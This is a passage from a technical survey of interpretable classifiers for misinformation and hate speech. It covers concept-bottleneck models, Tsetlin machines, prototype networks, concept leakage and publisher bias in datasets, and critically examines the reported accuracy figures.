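PASTEL then has to combine the answers without knowing which articles are false. A majority vote would give a spelling mistake as much weight as missing evidence, and it would count two nearly identical signals twice. Leite and colleagues instead use a statistical model that treats the true labels *Y* as unknown and chooses weights *w* to make the observed table of answers Λ as probable as possible:

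ŵ = argmin − log Σ_Y p_w(Λ, Y)

Roughly, a signal gets a high weight if it agrees with the others more than their overlap in meaning would explain. This works if falsehood causes the agreement, but if the signals agree because some articles have a tabloid style, the weights will identify that style instead.

The table gives the F1, averaged over the two classes, for PASTEL, for the same language model asked directly whether the article contains misinformation, and for RoBERTa fine-tuned on labelled articles from the same dataset:

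| Dataset | Direct question | PASTEL | RoBERTa with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| FakeNewsAMT (mostly politics) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Celebrity (celebrities) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Leite and colleagues report that PASTEL beats the direct question by 38.3% on average and reaches 86.7% of RoBERTa's performance. An 80% gain on the Celebrity dataset raises the average gain considerably, since the gain on the other three datasets was about 26%.

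PASTEL did better than RoBERTa when the training and test articles came from different datasets, with an average F1 of 0.75 against 0.46. PASTEL doesn't learn from labels, so a new dataset changes only its weights, whereas RoBERTa can carry over shortcuts and a threshold that no longer fits. After training on FakeNewsAMT, where half the articles are false, RoBERTa scored 0.21 on GossipCop, where 22% are false. Flagging every GossipCop article as false would score about 0.18. PASTEL had little or no advantage between the two celebrity datasets, and both systems scored 0.69 when trained on Celebrity and tested on GossipCop.

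On average, PASTEL missed 32.8% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 10.8% of the true ones. On GossipCop, it missed 49.3% and wrongly flagged 13.2%. Because true articles are much more common in that dataset, nearly half of its flags there would have been wrong.

Twelve of the 19 signals had a statistically significant association with the veracity label in all four datasets. The strongest were missing citations of documents, a misleading title, missing evidence, sensationalism, missing experts and a story that no other reputable outlet had reported. Bias and polarising language were significant in both political datasets but not in both celebrity ones, and the reverse was true of an informal tone.

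These tests compare the language model's answers with the article's label, not with a person's answers to the same questions, so they cannot show that the signal named "bias" detects bias. One of the strongest signals, whether other outlets reported the story, is especially doubtful because PASTEL does no search and the language model cannot determine this from the article. Even so, "Unsure" made up less than 10% of the answers for every signal.

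The signals also tend to appear together. The false articles that PASTEL caught triggered 7.57 signals on average, and those it missed triggered 0.91. Some difference is inevitable, since PASTEL flags articles for having signals, but a gap this wide suggests that the language model may form one overall impression of an article that influences many of its answers. The effect of removing signals is consistent with this. Dropping any single signal and recomputing the weights lowered F1 by at most 1.1% on average, and dropping "evidence" raised F1 slightly, despite that signal's strong association with the label. Moderators should therefore not treat eight signals against an article as eight independent reasons.

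The work began in 2023, and LLaMa2 is now several generations old. A current model would probably do better on both the direct question and the 19 smaller ones, so the gap between the two approaches may have changed. Researchers have since extended concept models for text in several ways, and two of the more thoroughly tested extensions concern content moderation.

### Adjectives as concepts for hate speech

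Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a classifier for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate speech). Its concepts are more than a hundred adjectives, such as "derogatory", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory", which social scientists helped to choose. For each adjective, a program prompts a Llama model with the question of whether the word describes the text, and records the probability that the reply begins with "yes" instead of a single answer. The same text therefore always gets the same values, which also distinguish a doubtful yes from a confident one.

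A small network then multiplies each adjective's value by a learned relevance between 0 and 1 and predicts the class from the results. It has about 76,000 parameters, compared with 278 million in the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The small network takes less computation to train, but the Llama model still has to answer one question per adjective for every text. A million posts a day would require more than 100 million answers.

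This table compares the adjective model with the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, which had the best average in the study, using F1 averaged over the classes:

| Dataset and task | Adjective model | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| GermEval: offensive posts in German | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| ELF22: open and covert trolling | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| HS-CS: hate, counter and neutral speech | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| CONAN: seven types of counter speech | 0.630 | 0.746 |
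| TSNH: counter speech or not | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.713 |

The model also beat the best earlier published result on four of the five datasets. Almost all of its average deficit comes from CONAN and TSNH. CONAN's classes include questions, humour and statements of fact, and adjectives describe a text's tone better than the kind of reply it is.

Fifteen colleagues who had not worked on the project rated the adjectives shown as explanations for CONAN replies. They rated 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. The share rated relevant was 62% for replies that stated facts and 25% for questions. These ratings measure plausibility. They were lowest for two of the classes that adjectives describe badly.

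The explanations have weaknesses that the ratings do not capture. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues publish one example each of hate, counter and neutral speech, with the ten most relevant adjectives for each. "Exclusionary" is on all three lists, including the one for a friendly comment about a film. The lists show how strongly each adjective was present after the relevance step, but not whether it counted for or against a class, which the network's hidden layer determines. In the hate speech example, "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" described the comment being answered, not the reply being classified. If a platform sent this list to the author of the reply, it would be blaming them for what someone else wrote.

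### Gated Concept Adapters name their concepts after training

Gated Concept Adapters need no list of concepts at all. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach a small module to each chosen layer of a transformer. The module converts every token's numbers into a few dozen concept values and uses gates to suppress some of them, then pools the rest into one summary per layer. The final prediction depends only on these summaries. For a label *k*, the support from concept *j* at layer *ℓ* is:

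support = a × c × w

Here *a* is the weight the model gives that layer for that label, *c* is the concept's value and *w* is the classifier's weight for it. Extra terms in the training objective push the model to use few concepts at a time and avoid duplicate concepts. After training, language models propose a name for each concept based on the phrases that activate it most.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the prediction uses the concepts by setting the concepts with the most support to zero and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of concepts at random. On comments that the model had correctly identified as toxic, the targeted removal lowered the predicted probability by 0.347 and the random removal by 0.003. For emotions in Reddit comments, the figures were 0.283 and 0.001.

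This comparison is a less demanding test than it appears. In the toxicity model, ten concepts account for about 96% of the total activation for a typical comment, so a random selection mostly removes values already close to zero. The support score also comes from the classifier's own arithmetic, so removing the highest-scoring concepts should lower the prediction in any model built this way. A control model trained without the extra terms, whose concepts were more redundant, had an even larger gap on the emotion task (0.368 against 0.282). Ranjbar and colleagues accept that the gap shows that the model relies on the concepts, but not that they have clean meanings.

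In a separate check, an automated auditor examined 100 concepts for each of three tasks, comparing each concept's name with the phrases behind it in three passes. By a strict standard, it accepted 65% of the names for emotions, 68% for news topics and 62% for toxicity. One concept named "Politics" responded mainly to sports and injuries, with phrases such as "knee" and "Champions League". Another was supposed to indicate negative moral character, but several of its examples were people saying thank you. If a moderator saw three of the toxicity names, and each had an independent 62% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable only about a quarter of the time.

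The accuracy lost by deciding through concepts varied by task. The last column is for a version that freezes an already fine-tuned classifier and trains only the concept modules and the head on top of it:

| Task | Measure | No concepts | Concepts trained with the model | Concepts on a frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotion labels | average F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.509 |
| Toxic comments | F1 for "toxic" | 0.716 | 0.708 | not tested |
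| Four news topics | accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.951 |
| Predicting a missing verb | accuracy | 0.527 | 0.508 | not tested |

In emotion classification, performance dropped mostly on rare emotions. F1 fell by an average of 0.124 for labels with fewer than 100 test examples, but by 0.029 for those with at least 500. This matters for misinformation because a new kind of false claim is also rare at first.

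The news-topic test included CB-LLM, a model by Sun and colleagues that starts from named concepts. ChatGPT lists concepts for the task, and a text-embedding model measures how close each text is to each concept. Ranjbar and colleagues ran CB-LLM once and got an accuracy of 0.945, about the same as their own Gated Concept Adapters. CB-LLM's concepts matched the four topics much more closely, scoring 0.82 against 0.51 on a measure of how specific each concept is to one topic. Other developers build language models around concepts from the start.

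Concepts can also let a developer change a model's behaviour on all inputs at once. Toxicity classifiers often react to the mere mention of a religious or ethnic group. Ranjbar and colleagues froze their model and trained only a set of multipliers on its concepts and a small correction to each label's score. Swapping one group's name for another then changed the raw score by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. F1 for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the predicted probabilities were less well calibrated on one of two measures.

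### How a concept can carry hidden information

A concept, like a rationale, can leak information about the label. Suppose the extractor in the four-concept example returns numbers between 0 and 1. For "no source cited", it might learn to give unsourced posts 0.95 if they resemble known hoaxes and 0.55 if they do not. A moderator would read both values as "yes". If a post is also sensational and promises a cure, the first value leads to a probability of 0.85 and the second to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the platform would act on the first post but not the second, although a moderator would see the same concepts in both.

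Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty itself is the entropy, *H*. For a concept with true value *c*, learned value ĉ and label *y*, the leakage from the label is:

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

If half the posts are misleading, *H*(*y*) is 1 bit. If knowing whether a post really cites a source gives 0.2 bits about the label, and the extractor's number gives 0.5 bits, the leakage is 0.3. A second score compares pairs of concepts in the same way, to detect a concept that carries information about another one:

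max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Measuring concept accuracy does not reveal leakage. On an artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that got 99% of the concepts and 99% of the labels right. They then intervened on every concept, replacing its learned value with the true one. One model was as accurate as a head trained on the true concepts. The other was 30 percentage points worse, because its head relied on information that the true concepts do not contain. A moderator who corrected concepts in a model like the second could make its verdicts worse.

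Across eight test conditions, the first leakage score had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with this loss of accuracy. The datasets were tables and images, so the size of the effect in text is unknown, but the causes apply to text as well:

- Training gives the concepts too little weight (a low λ).
- The concept values can hold more than they need to, for example an unlimited number where the concept is a yes or no.
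- The concepts are not enough to determine the label.
- The head is too simple for the true relation between the concepts and the label.

The third cause is hard to avoid in a misinformation classifier, because no list of properties of a text can settle whether its claims are true. When Parisini and colleagues removed some concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Avoiding the fourth cause can make the classifier harder to read. A weighted sum is the easiest head to read, but a linear head increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons where the true relation was nonlinear.

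Leakage was close to zero when the two functions were trained independently and every concept was rounded to yes or no. The drawback is lower accuracy. With the reduced lists of concepts, a head that received only the true values reached between 66% and 84%, compared with almost 100% for the full lists.

PASTEL follows most of this advice. It passes on only "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and its language model isn't trained on the veracity labels. An overall impression of an article could still affect the model's answers. The leakage score would count this effect, but computing it would require human answers to the 19 questions. The adjective model passes on probabilities, which leave more room for hidden information, and trains its head on them. The score is meaningless for Gated Concept Adapters because concepts named after training have no true values to compare with.

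### What ties a concept to its name?

*Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents PCGR, a classifier for posts that combine text and an image. PCGR generates its own concepts from posts that it classified badly. A multimodal language model explains why these posts are misleading and turns each explanation into a reusable question, such as whether the text exaggerates the event. The process runs for up to six rounds and adds at most five concepts in each. PCGR arranges the concepts in layers and combines their probabilities into a verdict.

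A new concept has to pass three filters. Its wording must differ enough from that of existing concepts, its predicted values must have a correlation of at most 0.9 with theirs, and its average probability must lie between 0.05 and 0.95. These filters remove duplicates and concepts that almost always or almost never apply, but they don't test whether the concept's values answer its question.

Neither does the main training objective:

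L = (1 − η) × L_veracity + η × L_ortho

The first term of the objective is the error on the final verdict, and the second discourages concepts from resembling each other. If the number beside "Does the text exaggerate the event?" tracked whether the photo looked professional, and this helped the verdict, the objective would not penalise it.

Two features of PCGR encourage its concepts to match their names. First, PCGR computes each concept's probability partly from a numerical encoding of the concept's question and a short description of the post that the language model writes for that concept. This makes it easier for the network to learn the intended meaning, but training does not require it to. Second, where a dataset labels the kind of manipulation, such as a distorted image or a mismatch between image and text, PCGR can train its first layer of concepts on those labels. These optional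 anchors can be tested against the labels, unlike the concepts that PCGR invents, which have none. On two datasets, PCGR identified the type of manipulation with an average F1 of 0.57 and 0.60 across the types.

PCGR classified 80.2%, 80.6% and 84.3% of posts correctly on three datasets, about six to eight percentage points more than the best competing detector. When it could not add concepts automatically, its F1 for the type of manipulation fell by about 13%. The concepts clearly help the verdict, but they could help just as much even if their names didn't describe what they measure.

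The numbers are also hard to interpret. In a published example, PCGR gives a post a final score of 0.21 and labels it fake, although Yang and colleagues define 1 as fake and 0 as real. The formula for combining concepts may explain this, because it multiplies each result by λ(1 − λ), where λ is a model setting. If λ lies between 0 and 1, this factor cannot exceed 0.25, so a score of 0.21 would be near the top of the range. A reader who took the score for a probability would conclude that the post was probably real.

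A small experiment could show whether the concepts' names are right. People would answer each concept's question for a few hundred posts, and the developers would compare those answers with PCGR's values. They would then replace the values with the human answers and check whether the verdicts stayed accurate.

### The extractor is usually a black box

In all of these systems, a neural network decides whether a concept applies. PASTEL's explanation can include "sensationalism", but nobody can follow how a model with 70 billion parameters decided that the concept applied. A critic could fairly say that the bottleneck shows how concepts lead to the final classification but leaves the concept judgments themselves unexplained.

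The defence is that people can check a concept without understanding how the extractor found it. A moderator cannot confirm from a post that 0.86 is the right score, but can see in a few seconds whether the post contains a link. If the extractor missed the link, the moderator can correct the value and use the head's arithmetic to see how the score changes. A wrong attribution cannot be corrected this way, because editing a word's LIME score does not change the verdict.

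How well this defence works depends on the concepts. It works for capital letters, spelling mistakes and missing citations. It works less well for "bias", which moderators may disagree about, and it fails for "not reported by other reputable outlets" unless someone searches for other coverage. An extractor can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. If it labels every article from a sensational publisher as sensational, it will often be right, and the error will appear only when that publisher prints something sober.

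Checking PASTEL's 19 answers also takes time. At five seconds per answer, a moderator would need more than a minute and a half for each article. If each answer were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 14% of articles would have no errors. A program could shorten the work by listing the answers whose correction would change the verdict first. If the classifier uses a weighted sum, the program can find these answers by subtraction, without running the extractor again.

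## Classifiers built from rules and stored examples

A Tsetlin machine classifies a text by checking which words are present or absent, without the neural network that a concept bottleneck uses to detect concepts. In *Explainable Tsetlin Machine Framework for Fake News Detection with Credibility Score Assessment*, Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao (2022) trained a Tsetlin machine on political and celebrity news.

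### Rules made of present and absent words

The machine's basic unit is the literal, which is either a word or its negation. The literal "not trump" is true of any text that lacks the word "trump". A clause joins several literals with AND, so it outputs 1 only if all of them are true of the text, and 0 otherwise. Half of the clauses for a class count in its favour (C⁺) and half count against it (C⁻). For a text *X*, the class receives:

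votes = Σ C⁺(X) − Σ C⁻(X)

The class with more votes wins. Every clause counts for exactly one vote.

For every literal, each clause has a small counter called a Tsetlin automaton, which determines whether the clause includes that literal. During training, rewards strengthen the automaton's current setting and penalties push it towards the opposite one. Bhattarai and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Building a wall on the U.S-Mexico border will take literally years", labelled "true news".

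Suppose one clause in favour of "true news" is "build AND wall AND years". It matches the sentence, so training extends it with other words from the sentence to "build AND wall AND years AND take AND U.S-Mexico". A second clause in favour fails to match because it also requires "take" to be absent, so training removes the literals that prevented the match. A third clause, "build AND take AND years", counts against "true news" but matches the sentence, so training adds literals that are false of the sentence, such as "not wall", until the clause stops matching.

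Anyone can check the first clause against a post by looking for five words, but the rule has nothing to do with whether the post's claim is true. The clause would also count in favour of a post claiming that the U.S.-Mexico wall will take 900 years to build.

### Accuracy against neural classifiers

Bhattarai and colleagues used 954 PolitiFact articles, 41% of them fake, and 20,233 GossipCop articles, 24% of them fake. They trained on three quarters of each set, tested on the rest, and repeated this five times. In the table, XLNet is a transformer similar to BERT, and HAN is an earlier network that puts attention weights on words and sentences.

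| Classifier | Accuracy on PolitiFact | Accuracy on GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| HAN | 0.837 | 0.742 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.833 | 0.793 |
| BERT | 0.880 | 0.850 |
| XLNet | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Tsetlin machine | 0.871 | 0.842 |

The Tsetlin machine came within about one percentage point of BERT on both datasets. Its lead over the older systems is less certain. Logistic regression and HAN scored below 76% on GossipCop, the accuracy a program would get by labeling every article real. Bhattarai and colleagues took these scores from earlier publications, which probably used a different mix of articles.

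They also report a higher F1 on GossipCop for the Tsetlin machine than for BERT, 0.896 against 0.79, but the two scores probably measure different things. With 24% fake articles and an accuracy of 0.842, F1 for the fake class cannot exceed about 0.75. Only the F1 for real articles can reach 0.896, and if that is the score reported, the machine missed about a third of the fake articles. BERT's 0.79 looks like an average over both classes, which would be about 0.78 for the Tsetlin machine.

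### Ten thousand clauses

The machine in these tests had 10,000 clauses. With the 20,000 words chosen for PolitiFact, each clause could include any of 40,000 literals, so training involved 400 million decisions about whether to include a literal in a clause. The base version of XLM-RoBERTa has fewer parameters than that.

Counting the literals does show what the machine learned. In clauses for fake PolitiFact articles, the most common non-negated word was "trump", with 297 appearances. In clauses for true ones, "not trump" appeared 1,252 times. The GossipCop clauses for fake articles relied on "source", "insider" and "rumors". A developer can see at once that these are shortcuts, without running LIME or SHAP. Another common word in the clauses for fake PolitiFact articles was "domain", which may be left over from the articles' web pages.

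Explaining a single verdict is harder, partly because most literals are negated. A post could count as fake because it does not contain "candidate", "debate", "reform" or "iraq", which are often negated in the clauses for fake articles. A short post lacks nearly every word in the vocabulary, so it satisfies nearly every negated literal. A moderator could confirm that the words are missing but would learn little from it.

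Bhattarai and colleagues also counted how often the machine's clauses used some of the words in one article about Alaska's attempts to sell its governor's jet. The clauses used "sold" 1,145 times and "jet" 1,142 times.

The machine also turns votes into a "credibility score" between 0 and 1:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^−k(votes for fake − votes for true))

A high score means that the article is probably fake, despite the score's name. The developer chooses *k*, which was 0.012 for PolitiFact and 0.02 for GossipCop. A lead of 90 votes gives a score of 0.75 with the PolitiFact value and 0.86 with the GossipCop value, so the score is not a probability, though it can rank articles for review.

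### Comparing a text with learned examples

A prototype classifier explains a verdict by pointing to similar texts. An encoder such as BERT turns the input into a list of numbers *x*, and training produces a small set of prototypes *p*ⱼ, which are lists of the same length. The classifier measures how similar *x* is to each prototype and adds up the results:

raw score = b + Σ wⱼ × similarity(x, pⱼ)

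The weight *w*ⱼ determines how strongly prototype *j* counts for or against the label "misleading", and *b* is a constant. Suppose a classifier with three prototypes receives the invented post "Doctors won't tell you that garlic cures flu":

| Training sentence nearest to the prototype | Weight | Similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cure that drug companies are hiding" | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
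| "Share this before they delete it" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "The ministry published the figures on Tuesday" | −3.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Raw score | | | 1.7 |

The probability of "misleading" is 0.85. Without the first prototype it would be 0.27, so the resemblance to the hidden-cure sentence decides the verdict.

Other models vary this design. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) describes a model that first finds the part of the text most relevant to each prototype, then combines the similarities with logistic regression or a decision tree. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used squared distances instead of similarities in *ProtoTEx*, and tested their classifier on propaganda, which is closely related to misinformation. Their data were 21,230 sentences from news articles, 35% of which contained propaganda.

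ProtoTEx has 20 prototypes, one of them reserved for sentences without propaganda. Training pulls each prototype towards at least one training sentence, and each sentence towards at least one prototype. With BART-large, another transformer, as its encoder, ProtoTEx had an F1 of 0.75 averaged over the two classes, the same as BART-large without prototypes. A classifier that looked up the nearest training sentences scored 0.67.

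### Would a moderator see the resemblance?

A prototype is a list of numbers, so a person can only see the training texts that lie near it. Das and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a scandal about the American politician Al Franken had "set off a feeding frenzy". The examples retrieved for it include one about Trump and a "witch hunt", one about what the FBI expects people to think, and one about a "Muslim spy ring". All three contain propaganda, but they use different techniques and make unrelated claims. A moderator could not tell from them whether the classifier had matched loaded phrases or American political scandals.

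In a test by Das and colleagues, such examples helped people only slightly in guessing the classifier's decisions. Participants saw a sentence with five training sentences that represented the most influential prototypes, and guessed the classifier's decision. They were right 50% of the time, compared with 43% when the five sentences were random. When the classifier was wrong, they guessed its decision correctly only 43% of the time.

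The examples also influenced people's judgments. Without help, participants recognised propaganda in 59% of cases. When they saw both the examples and the classifier's prediction, they were right 84% of the time when the classifier was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong.

Das and colleagues call the explanations "faithful by design" because the distances determine the verdict. This guarantee doesn't cover how the encoder places the text. If the encoder had learned to group articles by publisher, the nearest examples to a Reuters report would be other Reuters reports, and they would look like sensible evidence that the report was true. A developer could check for this by rewriting a text in another publisher's style and measuring how much its distance to each prototype changes.

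### Whole language models with readable output layers

In 2026, researchers applied both prototypes and concepts to models that generate text. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built PRISM, an otherwise ordinary transformer that predicts the next token through prototypes. The transformer's last block produces a list of numbers *z*. PRISM compares *z* with thousands of prototypes, keeps the most similar ones and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

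scores = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the similarity to prototype *i*, and *W* converts a list of numbers into token scores. The residual *r* is what remains of *z* after subtracting each active prototype multiplied by its similarity. In one example, a small PRISM model continues a story in which something broken "can be fixed with a little". One prototype favours "bit", another "help" and "work", and a third "love" and "care". Each prototype is also linked to training passages with similar continuations.

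Ley and colleagues compared PRISM models of 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters with ordinary models of the same size on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge. After training on 10 billion tokens of one dataset, the three smaller PRISM models were between 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points less accurate on average. The largest, which had a later and better configuration, was about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart (48.95% against 48.89%). On a second dataset, the largest model was 2.35 points less accurate and needed five times as much training text to match the ordinary model. The prototypes added only 1.7% to its parameters and slowed training by less than 3%.

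Steerling-8B uses named concepts instead of prototypes. It comes from Guide Labs, a company whose researchers also worked on PRISM. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. Before the output layer, a concept module rebuilds the transformer's result from three parts:

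h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 concepts. Language models tagged millions of passages, a program grouped the tags into concepts, and a language model named the concepts. The unknown part has three times as many concepts, which the model learned without names. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual.

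Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The models also differed in data and design, so this comparison cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module. They concluded that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale.

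Much of the computation in both models remains opaque. PRISM's prototypes act only at the output, so they cannot explain how the transformer arrived at *z*. Steerling has the same gap, and Madsen and colleagues write, "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Concepts account for 88% of the contributions to Steerling's token scores, but this figure includes unknown concepts, which have no names. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it made the model less capable.

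The concept names also need checking. In a blind test with 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted words typical of its concept. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50. These ratings are evidence that the names describe the training text, but they don't establish that Steerling uses each concept as its name suggests. In a steering test after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model towards them. The researchers then added a steering phase to the next stage of training.

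Neither model appears to have been tested on detecting misinformation or moderating users' posts. In the nearest experiment, Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 of PRISM's 16,384 prototypes to reduce sexual content in the text the model generates. The average amount of sexual content, scored from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while text quality stayed the same. Controlling what a model writes is a different task from judging what someone else has written. If PRISM were asked whether a post is misleading, its active prototypes might mostly concern how to complete an answer with "yes" or "no".

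### Readable parts, unreadable whole

A person can understand one Tsetlin clause in seconds, but reading 10,000 clauses at 20 seconds each would take more than 55 hours. The largest PRISM model uses 32 prototypes for each token, so a 100-token answer involves 3,200 contributions, plus the residuals. Steerling has about 135,000 concepts. ProtoTEx needs only 20 prototypes because most of its computation happens in an encoder that nobody can interpret.

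The usual remedy is to show only the largest contributions. This works if a few dominate, as in the garlic example. It fails for a Tsetlin machine, where every clause has one vote. If 620 clauses vote for "misleading" and 580 vote against it, no ten clauses explain the result, and one could just as easily pick ten that voted against it.

Explicit rules still have an advantage over ordinary network weights, because a program can search the rules. An auditor could list every clause that contains a politician's name, remove those clauses and count how many verdicts change. But a search finds only what the auditor thinks to look for. A publisher's style may be spread over hundreds of clauses that are made of common words and don't look suspicious individually.

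## Accuracy, shortcuts and Rudin's case for interpretable models

Most of the interpretable classifiers described so far score a little lower than a fine-tuned transformer on ordinary tests, and PASTEL scores much lower. A platform that adopted one would seem to accept more wrong verdicts in exchange for reasons people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers can usually avoid this loss of accuracy, and that post-hoc explanations of a black box are a poor substitute for an interpretable model. The paper mainly concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, so how much of the argument applies to posts and articles is a separate question.

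### Rudin's argument

Rudin first argues that any explanation imitating a black box must differ from it somewhere. If the explanation matched everything the black box computes, people could read the explanation and would not need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, and users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong have no good reason to trust any of them, or the black box itself.

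An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model could use race to approximate COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS never used it.

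Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests about as well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretability improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, because it helped the researchers find and correct problems in the data before training again.

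Rudin limits this claim mainly to structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's number of past offences. The number of times "cure" appears in an article is also easy to count, but what the count means depends on the surrounding sentences. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where the input is raw pixels, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

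### What 90% agreement can hide

The point about perfect explanations applies to surrogates of a whole classifier, but a narrower explanation can be completely correct without being able to replace the classifier. For example, an explanation can correctly state that deleting "shocking" lowers the garlic post's score from 0.90 to 0.40, but nobody could classify another post with that fact. Post-hoc explanations therefore don't have to be wrong, contrary to Rudin's claim, but they must be incomplete, and they mislead people who use them to answer a broader question.

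The 90% argument is stronger for misinformation classifiers than in Rudin's original version, because they flag few posts. The hypothetical platform in the first section flags 58,500 of its million daily posts. A surrogate that called every post harmless would agree with the classifier 94% of the time but disagree with it on every flagged post. Developers should therefore measure agreement on flagged posts separately. Even with 90% agreement on those posts, a surrogate would contradict the classifier on 5,850 of them a day.

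Post-hoc explanations can still be useful. The platform's software could delete the phrase an explanation highlights, run the classifier again, and withhold the explanation if the score hardly changed. This would catch some errors, though not the kind in the COMPAS example. Suppose most articles about vaccines in a dataset come from three unreliable sites. A surrogate could imitate the classifier by relying on the word "vaccine" while the classifier relied on those sites' style of headline. Their predictions would match until a reliable outlet wrote about vaccines.

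### New publishers remove much of the advantage

Whether interpretability reduces accuracy on raw text depends on how one measures accuracy. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) used NELA-GT-2018, which gives every article its publisher's label. The study first split the articles at random, as most researchers do, so the same publishers appeared in the training and test data. It then placed all of a publisher's articles in either the training or the test data, and repeated this with five different splits. *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers) made the same comparison on the following year's dataset, which covers 260 news sites. Half the test articles in each study were reliable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

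| Study | Classifier | Input | Accuracy, same publishers | Accuracy, new publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Logistic regression | Titles | 77.45% | 67.18% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa | Titles | 85.22% | 70.40% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa | Titles and articles | 96.94% | 80.36% |
| Bašić and colleagues | Logistic regression | Titles and articles | 83.75% | 74.48% |
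| Bašić and colleagues | DistilBERT | Titles and articles | 91.32% | 75.40% |

Every classifier lost between 9 and 17 percentage points, and the neural ones lost the most. With titles alone, RoBERTa's lead over logistic regression shrank from 7.8 points to 3.2, less than the typical variation between splits. DistilBERT's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 0.9. On new publishers, DistilBERT caught fewer of the unreliable articles than logistic regression (65% against 72%) but wrongly flagged fewer reliable ones (15% against 23%), so a platform could reasonably prefer either classifier.

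These results support Rudin's argument on a kind of data about which her paper makes no strong claim. The comparison is incomplete because Zhou and colleagues did not run logistic regression on the full articles, where RoBERTa did best. RoBERTa's score of 80.36% is also unstable. It rose above 90% on one split and fell below 60% on another, and the publishers RoBERTa classified best tended to resemble training publishers with the same label.

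Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the labels among the publishers, so that "unreliable" no longer reflected reliability. On a random split, RoBERTa still reached 95.04%, only two points less than with the real labels, and it could do so only by recognising publishers. The large drop on new publishers suggests that RoBERTa often relies on recognising them when the labels are real too, although the shuffled-label experiment cannot prove this.

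The effect is most extreme on ISOT, where all the real articles come from Reuters. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT on ISOT and got an F1 of 0.999 on other ISOT articles, but 0.354 and 0.224 on two other datasets. In the second, FakeNewsNet, about a quarter of the articles are fake, and the model's accuracy was 28.5%. That is close to the accuracy it would get by calling every article fake, which is what one would expect if it had learned to accept only articles that read like Reuters.

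Training on more publishers helps. When Kishi and colleagues added articles from NELA-GT-2019 to the training data, with their publishers' labels, F1 rose by an average of 27 points on unfamiliar datasets and fell by only 0.7 on familiar ones. But a model trained on NELA-GT-2019 alone scored 0.787 on that dataset and only 0.613 on the next year's, which has the same labelling policy and twice as many sources.

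### New events and reversed tone

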